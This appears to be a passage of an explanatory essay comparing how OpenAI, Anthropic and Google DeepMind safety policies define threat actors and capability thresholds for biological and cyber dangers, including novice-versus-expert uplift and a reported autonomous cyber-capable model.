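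OpenAI's method for choosing which dangers to track also gives more weight to weak actors. A danger qualifies only if the outcome would be impossible for that actor, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. A state that could already make a biological weapon would gain little new capability by this standard, even if AI made an attack more likely. The rule therefore tests for an increase due to AI and can't show which class of actor poses the greatest total risk.

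In an earlier policy, Anthropic justified its threshold for novices by saying that helping them could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve equally. The current policy justifies the higher threshold on the grounds that scarce expertise is the main barrier to developing new weapons. This threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The question is whether AI could replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people worldwide.

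States used to be more prominent in that policy. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026, the threshold referred instead to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic changed the wording again in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the May change as a clarification. The current definition could still cover a state programme, but it no longer prompts testers to consider one.

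Anthropic names state-backed users as a concern once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, because such rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries. It also recommends controls that would stop malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Forethought has a similar concern about the heads of AI projects. Anthropic recommends these standards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to meeting them unilaterally.

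Google DeepMind focuses on low- to medium-resourced actors because it expects them to gain the most from AI. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a powerful model, but it still recommends the same level of security as for weapons. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, and that stricter security would slow innovation. Its recommendation therefore depends on what defenders can do as well as on who the attacker is.

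The evidence on written tasks suggests that models may help trained people as early as they help novices, though a scale that puts novices below experts can give the impression that novices will benefit first. A company that waited for a model to help novices before testing it with experts could miss the more serious danger. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a model to reach the novice level first, but both would have to test with experts from the start to avoid missing that danger.

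For cyberattacks, the distinction between novices and experts may already be less useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest cyber danger level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Users of such a model need much less skill, so safeguards have to depend more on who has access and what they are trying to do.
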